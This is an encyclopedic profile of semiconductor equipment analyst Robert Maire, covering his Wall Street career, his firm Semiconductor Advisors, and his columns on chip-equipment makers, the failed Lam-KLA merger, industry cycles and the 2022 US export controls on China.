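# Robert Maire: semiconductor equipment analyst and founder of Semiconductor Advisors

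## Chip-making equipment and Maire's years on Wall Street

Robert Maire is a financial analyst who specialises in the companies that build chip-making machines. He covered their shares at four Wall Street firms, Morgan Stanley, Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (DLJ), Bear Stearns and Needham, and later founded Semiconductor Advisors, a research and consulting firm. Five companies supply most of the machinery in an advanced chip factory, or fab: ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Nobody makes leading-edge chips without machines from this group. The trade journalist Lapedus estimated in *Q1 '25 Equipment Earnings* (2025) that a leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion to build and equip, and most of that goes on equipment.

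### What the five companies make

A chip begins as a bare disc of silicon, called a wafer. The fab lays a thin film on the wafer and coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. It then prints a pattern into the resist with light, etches away the film that the pattern leaves exposed, and cleans and measures the result. It repeats this loop dozens of times, which adds up to hundreds of steps or more.

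ASML makes lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern by projecting light onto the resist using a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines mostly work at 193 or 248 nanometres, while the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, work at 13.5 nanometres. ASML rose to the top of its market during Maire's Wall Street years. In October 2000 it agreed to buy Silicon Valley Group for about $1.6 billion in shares, and its press release, *ASM Lithography Holding NV to acquire Silicon Valley Group Inc* (2000), called the combination the world's number one lithography supplier.

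Applied Materials and Lam Research compete in deposition and etch, the steps that add and remove material. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react and leave a solid film on the wafer. In physical vapour deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a metal target and they settle on the wafer. Etching mostly uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut through the film where the resist is gone. Applied sells a wider range of machines, including ones that polish wafers flat or implant ions in them. Lam depends more on makers of memory chips, whose stacked designs need very deep, narrow holes.

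KLA's main business is process control, which means inspecting and measuring wafers and masks during production. A fab that finds a defect after one step can correct that step, but if the defect shows up only in finished chips, the fab has already put weeks of work into every wafer that has it.

Tokyo Electron is best known for machines that coat wafers with resist and develop the pattern after exposure. Fabs usually link these machines directly to the lithography machine, so a fab that orders from ASML often orders from Tokyo Electron too. The company also competes with Applied and Lam in etch and deposition.

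### Why their orders swing

Equipment orders rise and fall much more than chip sales do. A chipmaker buys machines largely to add capacity, so its orders depend on how fast demand is growing. A chipmaker with 100 machines needs ten more a year to keep up with 10% growth. If growth slows to 5%, it needs only five, so its equipment orders halve while chip demand is still rising. If demand stops growing, it needs none. The delay between ordering machines and using them makes the swings larger, because several chipmakers order during the same shortage, their new capacity arrives together, chip prices fall, and they all stop ordering. Spending on new nodes (generations of chip technology) softens the drop, because a chipmaker that skips a node falls behind its rivals.

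The downturn of 2001 followed this pattern. Managers at Applied expected chip revenue to fall 13% that year and the industry's capital spending to fall 25% to 30%, according to Statementdog's *應用材料 (AMAT) 2001 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2001), a transcript of the company's earnings call of 15 May. Foundries in Taiwan and South-East Asia, which make chips that other companies design, were running at half their capacity. Applied's orders fell 44% in one quarter, from $2.43 billion to $1.35 billion, and cancellations and adjustments reduced the second figure to $1.05 billion. Applied had planned for two flat quarters at the start of 2000, but about six weeks in, customers decided to invest, and its revenue doubled. James Morgan, the chief executive, expected another such rush, saying "when it turns they'll all want it the same time".

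The central problem for equipment analysts was predicting when the market would turn. In *Is AMAT Ahead of Itself?*, an article for CNBC.com, Plotkin (2001) described a dispute that week between two analysts. Sue Billat of Robertson Stephens thought the sector had already hit bottom. Because the slump was in logic chips, which go out of date quickly, she expected that manufacturers would soon have to buy machines for newer designs. Brett Hodess of Merrill Lynch countered that share prices already reflected a 2002 recovery that might come late or be weak. He estimated that Intel would have spent two-thirds of its $7.5 billion budget by the middle of the year, leaving little for the months when Applied would need the orders. Hodess turned out to be closer. Standard & Poor's figures in *S&P Analysis Foresees Semiconductor Turnaround* show that equipment sales fell 41% in 2001 and another 33%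 in 2002, a combined drop of about 60%. Maire is not among the analysts Plotkin quoted or the questioners on Applied's call, so neither source gives his view of when the market would turn.

The cycle has since turned sharply upward. In August 2026 Applied forecast revenue of about $10.25 billion for its next quarter, 51% more than a year earlier, and expected demand from artificial intelligence to keep 2027 strong (Statementdog, *應用材料 (AMAT) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Applied also sells far more to China, which provided about $100 million, or 1% of its revenue, in 2000. By early 2025 China's share was 25%, which Lapedus reported as a decline.

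### From Stony Brook to Needham

Maire holds bachelor's degrees in electrical engineering and computer science from the State University of New York at Stony Brook. He began his career in finance managing technology, first in the information technology division of Bankers Trust and then in the equivalent group at Morgan Stanley. He then became a research analyst at Morgan Stanley, covering semiconductor equipment, computer peripherals, wireless companies and "specialized systems". He moved to DLJ in 1996 to cover chip equipment, went on to Bear Stearns, and joined Needham in May 2004. This career history comes from the profile that accompanied his appearances in The Wall Street Transcript, which publishes interviews with analysts and executives.

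The profile gives no dates for Maire's time at Bankers Trust or Morgan Stanley, or for his move from DLJ to Bear Stearns. He had moved by June 2002, when *Semiconductor Capital Equipment* (2002), an interview with him in The Wall Street Transcript, identified him as Bear Stearns's analyst. Credit Suisse had bought DLJ on 3 November 2000, according to a later order from the Maine Office of Securities. Analysts often leave when their firm is taken over, and Maire may have left then, but that is only a guess.

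According to his biography for SEMI (2024), the trade association of the chip equipment and materials industry, Maire covered equipment companies for more than 20 years and was among the first Wall Street analysts to do so. The dated part of the record covers about nine years, from DLJ in 1996 to a Needham appearance in 2005. The rest would have to fall in his undated years at Morgan Stanley or later at Needham, which is possible. The claim that he was among the first is harder to judge. Edward White of Lehman Brothers, a fellow panellist, had followed equipment and other electronics companies for 23 years, since the late 1970s, according to his profile in The Wall Street Transcript (2001). Maire may still have been early, but other analysts covered the industry before he did.

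Better evidence of Maire's standing among his peers comes from The Wall Street Transcript, which included him in five roundtables on chip equipment between 1998 and 2004, alongside analysts from firms such as Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs and Sanford C. Bernstein. At the first, The Wall Street Transcript's *Roundtable Forum* (1998), Mark Fitzgerald of Merrill Lynch estimated the equipment business at roughly $30 billion a year worldwide. Maire's profile also mentions a citation in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of earnings-estimate accuracy and several years of rankings in *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that polls fund managers about analysts, but does not give his rank. John Pitzer of Credit Suisse, not Maire, ranked first in 2002 and 2003, according to Pitzer's own profile in The Wall Street Transcript (2002).

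### Research and share offerings

Maire worked at all four firms as a sell-side analyst, publishing research for the investor clients of a bank or broker. The work involved reading company filings, questioning managers, checking with customers and suppliers, building a financial model, and writing a report with a recommendation and a price target. Such reports could move share prices. In the 2001 downturn, Credit Suisse First Boston cut its ratings on a wide range of chip and equipment makers, which The Irish Times reported in *CSFB downgrades hit technology stocks*.

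In the 1990s the same analysts also helped their banks win business from the companies they rated. The *Complaint* that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, filed against Bear Stearns gives the fullest description of this practice at one of Maire's employers. It covers July 1999 to June 2001. A company that planned to sell shares would invite several banks to compete for the work. Bear Stearns sent the analyst along with its bankers, who brought a "pitch book" that in some cases named the analyst, praised the analyst's reputation and promised research coverage after the sale. If the bank won, the analyst might help examine the company and speak to investors on the road show, the tour that markets an offering. Once the shares were trading, Bear Stearns generally began coverage, and colleagues expected the first rating to be a "Buy".

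Investment banking brought Bear Stearns more than $965 million in 2000, about 18% of its net revenue. Analysts' annual business plans had a section on banking, and their help with deals was one of several factors in their pay. One analyst wrote in her plan that if she were any more aggressive about banking, her office would be on the bankers' floor. A supervisor told another that dropping coverage of a company required permission from the trading desk and the bankers. During the period, Bear Stearns issued no "Unattractive" or "Sell" ratings in the sectors the SEC selected, even though the market fell sharply.

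The head of research, however, told analysts that no formula linked their bonuses to banking revenue, and a company selling shares had good reason to want an analyst who understood its machines. According to NASD, then the self-regulator of American brokers, Bear Stearns settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The findings also do not show anything about Maire himself, because the SEC did not name the analysts in these examples and he may not have joined the firm until after the period ended.

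The case was part of a settlement worth about $1.4 billion that regulators reached with ten large firms in April 2003. The ten included Bear Stearns, Maire's employer at the time; Morgan Stanley, an earlier employer; and Credit Suisse First Boston, the new owner of another. The firms had to separate research from banking, both physically and in their reporting lines. Bankers could no longer influence coverage or analysts' pay, and analysts could no longer join pitches or road shows. For five years, the firms also had to supply clients with research from independent providers. Needham, which Maire joined thirteen months after the settlement, was not a party to it, but by then NASD and the New York Stock Exchange had written many similar limits into the rules for all their members.

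Maire was still questioning managers on 17 May 2005, when he joined Applied's quarterly call, transcribed in Statementdog's *應用材料 (AMAT) 2005 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2005). A different analyst now spoke for Bear Stearns. Applied had just forecast a 5% to 10% fall in orders, and most of the discussion concerned the foundries, whose orders were at a historic low. Maire asked whether memory makers, the other large group of customers, would keep spending on DRAM, the working memory of computers, although that market had weakened. He also asked how much DRAM capacity they were converting to flash, which keeps data without power. The chief executive replied that they were moving many of their older fabs to flash while putting most of their newest investment into DRAM. After two follow-up questions from Maire, he said that memory spending would roughly match what customers had announced and stay constant through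 the year. If memory spending did hold steady, the forecast depended on when foundry orders recovered.

### Financier or former executive?

Maire's SEMI biography calls him "responsible" for billions of dollars that companies including Applied Materials, KLA, ASML and Cymer, a maker of light sources for lithography, raised in initial public offerings and other financing, "more than any other financial professional in the industry". This is his own account, and no independent source supports the superlative. Based on the dates, he could have worked on some of the deals. ASML first sold shares to the public in February 1995, in a $170 million transaction, and Philips sold another $266 million of ASML stock two years later, according to the company history *ASML Holding NV*. Maire was probably at Morgan Stanley during the first sale and had joined DLJ by the second. Applied and KLA had been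 public since 1972 and 1980, so any money he helped them raise came from later financing.

It is also unclear what "responsible" would mean here. Several banks usually share a large offering, and the prospectus lists those banks and the number of shares each one underwrites, but not the analyst whose reputation helped win the mandate. Maire could well have contributed to billions of dollars of offerings, but so could other leading analysts in the sector, and there is no published measure that would rank him above all of them.

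The same list of companies may explain any confusion about whether Maire was an executive at Applied Materials or KLA. SemiWiki's *Semiconductor Advisors Wiki* (2020), a page on the industry site that carries his column, calls him an "industry veteran", which could suggest that he worked for an equipment maker. But an executive job at either company would conflict with both of his detailed biographies. The SEMI version mentions the two companies only as businesses he helped to finance, and the career described in The Wall Street Transcript runs from Bankers Trust to Needham with no job at a manufacturer. The biographies are the better evidence, since a man promoting his knowledge of the industry is unlikely to have left out an executive job at one of its largest companies.

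## Semiconductor Advisors and its column on the equipment makers

Semiconductor Advisors, the firm Maire founded after working on Wall Street, sells research, consulting and strategic advice to investors and chip industry companies. According to SemiWiki, the firm's consulting clients include hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and corporate buyers, and its services include valuing merger targets. The firm's founding date is not public, but it probably falls between May 2005, when Maire was still at Needham, and November 2014, when the financial news site Benzinga was already reporting on the firm's notes. Maire (2019) discussed the industry's financial outlook at a 2019 manufacturing conference in Saratoga Springs, New York, and he was on the programme of a SEMI forum in 2024.

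The firm's newsletter, Semiwatch, was available by subscription in 2016. According to Maire's 2024 biography for SEMI, he has "recently" resumed publishing it, but that wording may be years old. The biography lists the firm's specialities as chip equipment and clean technology, as Benzinga did in March 2017. By October 2024 the firm's own description no longer included clean technology.

### Independence and its limits

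In a note at the foot of his column *ASML surprise not a surprise (to us)*, Maire (2024) describes the firm as a registered investment adviser and its opinions as "unbiased" compared with other sources. American law generally requires anyone paid to advise on securities to register with the SEC or a state. An adviser must act in its clients' interest and disclose its conflicts to them. Registration does not mean that a regulator has endorsed the advice, and a reader of a free column is not usually a client.

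Leaving the banks removed the conflict that the SEC described at Bear Stearns. Semiconductor Advisors does not underwrite share offerings, so Maire is under no pressure to help it win underwriting business from the companies he writes about. SemiWiki's company page credits the firm with "no conflicts of interest", but other conflicts are possible. The firm advises "industry participants" as well as investors, so an equipment maker could be both a client and a subject of the column. A firm that advises on mergers may also have an interest in a deal that its founder writes about, and Maire or his clients may own shares in the companies he covers. Neither the October 2024 column nor a full column from 2016 includes a statement about holdings or about which companies pay the firm. There is no evidence that any of the five big equipment makers was a client when he wrote about it, but readers of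 the column have no way to check.

### The column

Maire was posting on SemiWiki's forum by October 2015, and his columns there go back at least to October 2016. One copy of the site showed 249 posts in the firm's category. Maire published at least 20 columns in 2024 and at least seven in 2025. As of April 2026, the newest column listed on SemiWiki was dated 12 October 2025.

Most columns cover a company's quarterly results. They open with about four headline points, go through the figures and the company's guidance, and usually finish with a view on the shares. In February 2025, for example, Maire called Applied's quarter in line with expectations but its guidance weak. He suspected that Applied was losing market share in China on top of the sales blocked by export rules, and he thought its strong leading-edge business was too small to make up the difference. Other columns report from trade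 shows or comment on Intel, Samsung and the US government. The column of 1 April 2024, in which ASML moves to the United States and Nvidia changes its name, is an April Fools' joke.

Tokyo Electron gets much less space than the other four. Between August 2022 and October 2025, each of the others had several columns about its results, but none of the columns listed for that period has Tokyo Electron in its headline. It appears in passing, for instance as one of four companies that Maire thought sanctions on China had helped. This may be because its shares trade in Tokyo and Maire writes mainly for American investors.

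The regular format lets Maire follow one issue for years. In August 2022 he worried that KLA was losing share in "patterning", the part of its business that includes mask inspection. By February 2025 he was still reporting that mask inspection "continues to slip", even as KLA's wafer inspection business did very well.

He also describes fairly consistently the order in which a change in the cycle reaches the equipment makers. Lithography machines take the longest to deliver, so chipmakers order them first, and ASML sees an upturn or downturn before the others. KLA follows soon after. Applied and Lam see the change later because deposition and etch machines have shorter lead times. When ASML's orders more than tripled from one quarter to the next at the end of 2023, Maire estimated that Lam was three or four quarters behind.

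### Lam's attempt to buy KLA

On 21 October 2015 Lam agreed to buy KLA, then called KLA-Tencor, for $67.02 a share. Reuters' *Antitrust Concerns Scuttle Major Chip Industry Acquisition* (2016) valued the deal at $10.6 billion. Semiconductor Advisors called the combined company a "dream team" in a note to clients. But according to Semiconductor Digest's *KLA-Tencor, Lam Research call off merger deal*, Maire named regulatory approval as the biggest issue from the start, because a merger between Applied and Tokyo Electron had just failed. The Department of Justice's *Applied Materials Inc. and Tokyo Electron Ltd. Abandon Merger Plans* records that those two companies gave up after the government rejected their proposed remedy.

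Lam and KLA argued that their products did not overlap, so the merger would not remove a direct competitor. In a forum post soon after the announcement, Maire objected that chipmakers use KLA's machines to judge how well other companies' machines work. He asked whether Intel, if it used etch machines from Hitachi, would want Lam measuring the results. He thought the merger might give Lam an inside advantage over every rival in deposition and etch.

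Maire raised this to argue that ASML would make a better owner. ASML's remaining competitors in lithography, Nikon and Canon, were already so weak that biased measurements could hardly hurt them. He also argued that the industry needed a machine to inspect masks for EUV lithography, and that ASML would have every reason to pay for its development, which he thought would cost at least $500 million. Lam would not, because it was profiting from EUV's delay. Without EUV, chipmakers had to build up fine patterns in several passes, each requiring extra deposition and etching. This second argument is weaker against Lam, since Maire also wrote that KLA had almost no chance of developing the machine on its own.

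Despite these doubts, he expected the deal to go through, though by the end of 2016 rather than the middle of the year as the companies planned. A year later he had cut the odds to "30 to 40%" at best. In the first of three columns that SemiWiki carried on the deal, he tried to infer from the delay what the Justice Department wanted. If it had only wanted KLA to keep customers' data away from Lam, he argued, the parties could have settled quickly, because KLA had protected such data for years. The long silence suggested to him that the department wanted KLA to sell or license part of its measurement business, which would take three to six months. Regulators in South Korea, Japan and China would still have to agree, and KLA's board could walk away on 20 October.

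The companies abandoned the deal on 5 October. According to KLA-Tencor (2016), the department had told them that it would not continue with the consent decree, or court-enforced settlement, that they had been negotiating. Neither side owed a break-up fee. Maire's forecast was sound, but his column did not appear on the free site SemiWiki until 9 October, four days after the deal ended. He had plainly written it earlier, since it treats 20 October as a date to prepare for.

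The Department of Justice's *Lam Research Corp. and KLA-Tencor Corp. Abandon Merger Plans* explains the government's objection. KLA led several markets for inspection and measurement, and other equipment makers needed its machines and services to develop their own products. After the merger, Lam could have delayed their access to both. A rival that got a new KLA machine six months late, for example, might not have been ready when chipmakers chose equipment for their next node.

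In the third column, also posted on 9 October, Maire wrote that the industry had only a few "widget makers" and one dominant "widget inspector", so letting a maker buy the inspector would "obviously" be anti-competitive. His 2015 post, written when he still expected approval, used no language that strong but already contained the core of the argument. Both he and the department objected to one competitor controlling a tool that the others depended on, though Maire had stressed biased measurement in the customer's fab and the department stressed delays in rivals' development work.

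Twigg of Pacific Crest was harder on the government, calling its terms "too onerous to reasonably meet", according to Semiconductor Engineering. He thought the deal's collapse left Lam well placed for near-term spending on flash memory and was neutral to slightly negative for KLA. But Maire expected KLA to do better, because Lam had built its strategy around the purchase while deposition and etch were becoming commodities. He advised investors to buy KLA at about 12 times earnings, below its usual 14 to 15. Farhan Ahmad of Credit Suisse told clients that investors had already assumed the deal would probably fail, according to Benzinga's *KLA-Tencor And Lam Research Terminate Proposed Merger; Credit Suisse Not Surprised*.

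### ASML's weak orders in October 2024

On 15 October 2024, ASML mistakenly published its third-quarter results a day early. Its orders came to about 2.6 billion euros (Maire wrote dollars), less than half of what analysts expected, and its shares fell more than 16%. The day's losses across equipment companies exceeded a year of the industry's revenue, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– ASML's Miss*.

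Maire argued the next day that the industry had split in two, with very strong and lasting demand for AI chips but weak demand for most others. Intel and Samsung had got worse in recent months. He thought investors were wrong to bid up the whole sector because of Nvidia's success, since AI accounted for so little of the market. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors, made up a single-digit percentage of all memory, and Nvidia's processors used only the most advanced part of the industry's capacity. Sales at Applied, Lam and KLA had not risen as sharply as in past recoveries, although their share prices had. He also expected Chinese chipmakers, which had been buying machines early for fear of sanctions, to slow their purchases.

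Maire remained positive on Nvidia and told investors to look for companies that benefited directly from AI. He still considered ASML a great company but thought its shares had become too expensive.

He introduced all this with "We told you so", which was mostly true. In January 2024 he had warned that chip shares were running ahead of the industry, and in August that AI was the only bright spot in Applied's results. The research firm TechInsights agreed that ASML's miss should not have been a surprise. But Maire's timing had been less consistent. In May he had written that KLA was past the bottom of the cycle and that 2025 would probably bring a stronger recovery.

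Maire doubted that AI could lift equipment sales while the rest of the industry stayed weak. He called a full recovery on that basis "difficult, if not impossible", and expected the other equipment makers to follow ASML down. Instead, worldwide equipment sales reached a record $135 billion in 2025, according to a figure accompanying Li (2026), *AI chip race lifts semiconductor equipment sales to record US$36.55bn*. His description of the split may still have been right, but his reasoning was weak because he judged AI by its share of the chip market. Equipment sales depend on its share of new investment, so a small product can fill an equipment maker's order book if nearly all the new factories are for that product. Maire had evidence of this by December 2024. His column on the memory maker Micron, whose headline points are listed in Maire (2025), *AMAT China Collapse and TSMC Timing Trimming*,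 said that HBM was taking most of the capital spending while spending on flash memory was close to zero.

### August 2025: a pause or a downturn?

In July 2025 ASML told investors that it could not confirm growth in 2026. Its machines take 12 to 18 months to deliver, as Fortune (2025) noted, so its caution suggested that chipmakers might be planning to spend less. Lam then reported a good quarter but forecast a flat second half. On 3 August Maire asked in a headline whether a "pause" was coming. He wrote that it was unclear whether the industry had reached a peak, was absorbing machines it had already bought, or was going through a normal cycle.

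The evidence was mixed. Lam had just raised its estimate of 2025 spending on wafer fab equipment from about $100 billion to about $105 billion, according to AllMind's *LRCX Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. But *Summit downgrades Lam Research on limited catalysts beyond 2025* (2025) reported that the research firm Summit Insights cut its rating on Lam the same week because it expected spending to moderate in 2026.

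Applied's results in mid-August seemed to settle the matter. The company forecast revenue of $6.70 billion for its next quarter, while analysts had expected $7.33 billion, according to a wire report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Managers gave three reasons, according to *Story Stocks*, a column on the investor site Briefing.com. Chinese customers were still putting into use the machines they had bought in 2023 and 2024. Applied assumed it would not receive its pending export licences during the quarter. Orders from leading-edge customers had become uneven, partly because of the timing of new fabs.

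Maire grouped these into two losses of about $500 million each, one from China and export rules and the other from a delay at TSMC, the largest foundry. Their total exceeds the $630 million gap between Applied's forecast and analysts' expectations, so he may have used a different baseline, or other business may have offset some of the loss. On 17 August he wrote that the cycle had slowed to single-digit growth and had now "rolled over to negative", a much firmer conclusion than the question he had raised two weeks earlier.

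Harlan Sur of JPMorgan read the same forecast differently. He thought the drop in Chinese demand and the erratic foundry orders reflected the timing of spending more than any structural problem. Maire himself had blamed timing for the TSMC half of the shortfall. A chipmaker that delays a fab by two quarters still buys the machines, so a delay alone does not mean that the cycle has turned. But Maire's reading had some support, since TrendForce (2025) noted that ASML and Tokyo Electron had also sounded cautious about 2026. With three of the five largest suppliers guiding lower or hedging, it was reasonable to fear a downturn.

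The decline did not come. Equipment sales reached a record $36.55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 14% from a year earlier (SEMI, 2026). Growth rose to 23% in the second quarter, SEMI (2026) reported in September. In the third quarter, sales grew 45% to $48.84 billion, a third straight record, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). Those growth rates imply sales of about $32 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly $34 billion in the third, when Maire wrote, so they show no sign of a worldwide decline even then.

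As a forecast for the industry, Maire's sentence was wrong, and Sur's was closer. It would be more accurate if he meant only Applied, which had forecast a drop, but he wrote "cycle", a term he uses for the whole industry. The episode also shows a risk of writing about one company's quarter at a time. Applied had unusually large sales in China, 35% of its total that quarter, so a problem there was a weaker guide to spending in Taiwan and South Korea, where chipmakers were building for AI.

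By October Maire's emphasis had changed. After SEMICON West, the industry's main American trade show, he wrote that AI demand "seems bottomless" but might distort the industry, and that a memory boom to support AI "could be huge but scary". SEMI's analyst was more optimistic at the show, forecasting three strong years for equipment, but named a slowdown in AI investment as the biggest risk.

Maire did not explain in his headline points what kind of distortion he had in mind. He may have meant that chipmakers would put so much capacity into AI that other chips became scarce and expensive. The forecasts for 2026 in *Semiconductor Market Outlook*, a June presentation from TechInsights (Metodiev, 2026), are consistent with that. TechInsights expected chip sales to grow 110% but the number of chips to grow only 11%, so the average chip would bring in nearly 90% more money. Some of that increase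 comes from a shift towards more expensive AI chips and some from higher prices, but the totals do not separate the two. Equipment sales were expected to grow only 27%, so most of the extra revenue was not yet going into new machines. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports that chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter, up 24.1% from the second.

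## How he came to write on China, and the export rules of October 2022

On Friday 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, the largest buyer of such machines. Six days later, Maire wrote in *Semiconductor China Syndrome Meltdown and Mayhem* (2022) that the rules should not have surprised anyone. More than 20 years earlier he had worked on the share offering of SMIC, China's largest foundry, when the United States kept China two nodes behind the leading edge. He also said he had been writing and speaking about the US-China contest in chips for "7-8 years", longer than anyone he knew of.

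### The SMIC offering and the two-node limit

SMIC listed in New York and Hong Kong in March 2004, about eighteen and a half years before the column, so Maire's date is slightly too early. His connection to the offering is plausible. SMIC's *Amendment No. 6 to the Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2004), a draft prospectus, lists Bear Stearns among eight US underwriters, led by Credit Suisse First Boston and Deutsche Bank. Maire was probably still at Bear Stearns, since he moved to Needham, also an underwriter, that May, according to The Wall Street Transcript. FinanceAsia's *China's SMIC mandates HK/NY flotation* reported that Bear Stearns had earlier been one of five banks shortlisted for a possible third lead role.

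Maire's role is less clear. By then the 2003 research settlement barred Bear Stearns's analysts from pitches and road shows, so he may have done little more than study SMIC and prepare to cover its shares. His biography for SEMI names nine companies he helped to finance, but not SMIC. At the proposed price, SMIC and its existing shareholders were selling between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion of stock, and SMIC later reported receiving about $1 billion of the proceeds.

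Maire calls the old limit "N-2", where N is the newest node in production. In early 2004 Intel was starting to sell chips made at 90 nanometres, so one node back was 130 and two back was 180. Under N-2, a Chinese foundry could have bought machines for 180-nanometre chips, but would have had to wait for 130-nanometre machines until the leading chipmakers reached 65.

SMIC was already ahead of that schedule. According to its prospectus, it made chips at nodes from 350 down to 130 nanometres, which put it one node behind Intel. Maire says the limit faded over time, and perhaps that had already begun. Officials may have applied it loosely, or SMIC may have made 130-nanometre chips partly on machines it had bought for older nodes.

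The prospectus warns that SMIC and its suppliers needed US licences for certain equipment, and mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 33 countries agreed to control exports of technology with military uses. It does not mention a two-node rule among these risks, so N-2 was more likely a habit of the officials who granted licences than a written regulation. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described much the same policy in a September 2022 speech, saying the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead.

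### His China columns before the rules

Seven or eight years before the column would be 2014 or 2015. China set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, so an equipment analyst had good reason to take an interest then, but we have only Maire's word for the early date. By August 2019 he was treating the subject as familiar. His column of 6 August, written in a Shanghai hotel room, was headlined "The China trade issue is back with a vengeance!", according to SemiWiki. That December he argued that China would disrupt the memory business first, starting with DRAM, as Japanese companies had done before. In 2020 he gave a talk called "Will China Beat US in Chips?" at a SEMI manufacturing conference.

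On 1 December 2020, after press reports that the US government would blacklist SMIC, Maire asked in a headline whether the company was a "Dead Fab Walking". He expected Washington to cut off all American help and SMIC to fail slowly. When the Commerce Department restricted SMIC later that month, he wrote that it had confirmed his prediction, although the restriction he described covered only technology for 10 nanometres or better (SemiWiki). SMIC survived and kept improving its chips.

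In July 2022 Maire wrote about reports that Washington wanted ASML to stop selling DUV lithography machines to China. ASML already could not sell its EUV machines there, but a DUV ban would reach much further, because fabs use DUV for older chips and for most layers of new ones. Maire concluded that the United States wanted "to kill, not just wound" the Chinese chip industry, according to SemiWiki. He thought the CHIPS Act, a bill to subsidise American fabs, had failed, and he asked whether the embargo was a substitute for it. Congress passed the bill before the end of the month, and the administration still went on to tighten export controls.

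### What the rules restricted

The October rules limited China's access to advanced processors and supercomputer parts, including chips that foreign companies made with American equipment. They also covered machines, parts and services for Chinese fabs that made advanced chips. The threshold for logic chips was 14 or 16 nanometres and below, with separate limits for DRAM and flash memory. Americans needed a licence to support production at such fabs, even if they worked for a foreign company. In *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), the law firm Gibson Dunn called the result an "effective embargo" on the technology.

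Some of these restrictions were already in force. Earlier in 2022 the US government had sent KLA, Lam and Applied letters that effectively stopped them from shipping equipment to wholly Chinese-owned fabs making advanced logic chips, according to Nellis, Freifeld and Alper's *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules* (2022).

### A "nuke" but not an earthquake

Maire opened his column by saying the Commerce Department had dropped a "100 page nuke" on the industry. He compared the restrictions to an oil embargo, "but even worse". A few paragraphs later he called them "far from the earthquake" that investors and analysts saw. He argued that market forces had already put China two or more nodes behind, so the government was only formalizing an existing gap, and that what had changed was investors' perception.

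The second claim is wrong as a description of the rules. TSMC's most advanced chips in volume production were then at 5 nanometres, so the old N-2 limit, two nodes back, would have allowed China 10. The new rules ruled out 14 as well, which left 20 or 22 nanometres, four nodes behind TSMC, as the newest node that China could freely equip. SMIC had been making 14-nanometre chips since 2019, so the new rules restricted equipment for a node it had already reached.

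The new limit was also fixed. Under N-2, each advance at the leading edge opened another node to China, whereas under a fixed limit the gap widens every time TSMC moves ahead. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022), Commerce officials said in a briefing on the day of Maire's column that the aim was now to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from Sullivan's speech.

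Equipment makers could have lost a lot of money even if the gap had stayed the same, because a chipmaker two nodes behind and trying to catch up is an excellent customer. China provided about a third of revenue at both Applied and Lam, according to Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place Appendix* (2022). Rhodium's high estimate assumed that the companies would lose sales in proportion to the share of Chinese capacity at 22 nanometres or below, which was 32%. It included 22 nanometres, the last node with flat transistors, because a fab upgrading from there would need to make FinFETs, which have a raised fin, and could therefore come under the rules.

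| Company | China revenue | Estimated loss | Loss as share of global revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.5 billion | $0.7–2.4 billion | 3–10% |
| Lam Research | $5.4 billion | $0.5–1.7 billion | 3–10% |

Lam's own estimate was higher, at $2 billion to $2.5 billion for 2023. These are serious losses for a profitable company, but far smaller than losing all of China. The two claims are compatible only if they are weakened to mean that the rules hurt China's most advanced fabs badly and the equipment makers moderately. Maire did not put it that way, and three days later he was more alarmed, writing in *Chip Train Wreck Worsens* (2022) that the equipment industry had seen "their largest market cut off overnight". If that was true, investors had been right about the earthquake. But he also reported in the same column that the sanctions seemed to target only leading-edge technology,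 which fits his calmer view much better.

### Which machines, and which licences?

Maire had a stronger case when he called 14 nanometres a "very fuzzy line". Many of the cleaning, deposition and etch machines that a fab uses for 14-nanometre chips also make much older types of chip. A broad reading of "equipment that can make 14-nanometre chips" would therefore include machines that had been on sale for decades. A narrow reading might cover only the lithography machines that set the width of the lines on a chip. He also saw a middle option that would cover the machines that process the wafer but not those that inspect and measure it, which would have spared much of KLA's business.

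The Commerce Department settled much of this by considering the fab as well as the machine. It controlled certain advanced deposition machines throughout China, but the broader restriction applied to almost any American equipment going to a fab that made chips beyond the limits. An ordinary etch machine could therefore need a licence at one Chinese fab and not at another. Maire's view on 16 October was close to this. He expected decisions to be made "case by case", depending largely on who the customer was.

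Maire thought the damage from the rules would depend on licences, and that nobody could measure it until the government had approved or refused some. "Anyone who says they know the exact impact on the industry is lying," he wrote. The day before, Applied had estimated that it would lose $250 million to $550 million of sales in the quarter ending 30 October and a similar amount in the next, according to investingLive's *More on US ban chips to China* (2022), which cited Reuters. The top of that range was more than double the bottom, which gives his view some support. But Maire's own range, from almost no effect to a virtual ban on business with China, was too wide for any outcome to prove it wrong.

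The first exceptions went to foreign companies with fabs in China. TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix reportedly received licences just before the announcement, according to RANE's *The U.S. Deals China's Semiconductor Sector With Its Biggest Blow Yet* (2022). Maire noted that the exceptions lasted only a year. He thought this limit would make such companies reluctant to invest more in China and make fabs elsewhere more attractive.

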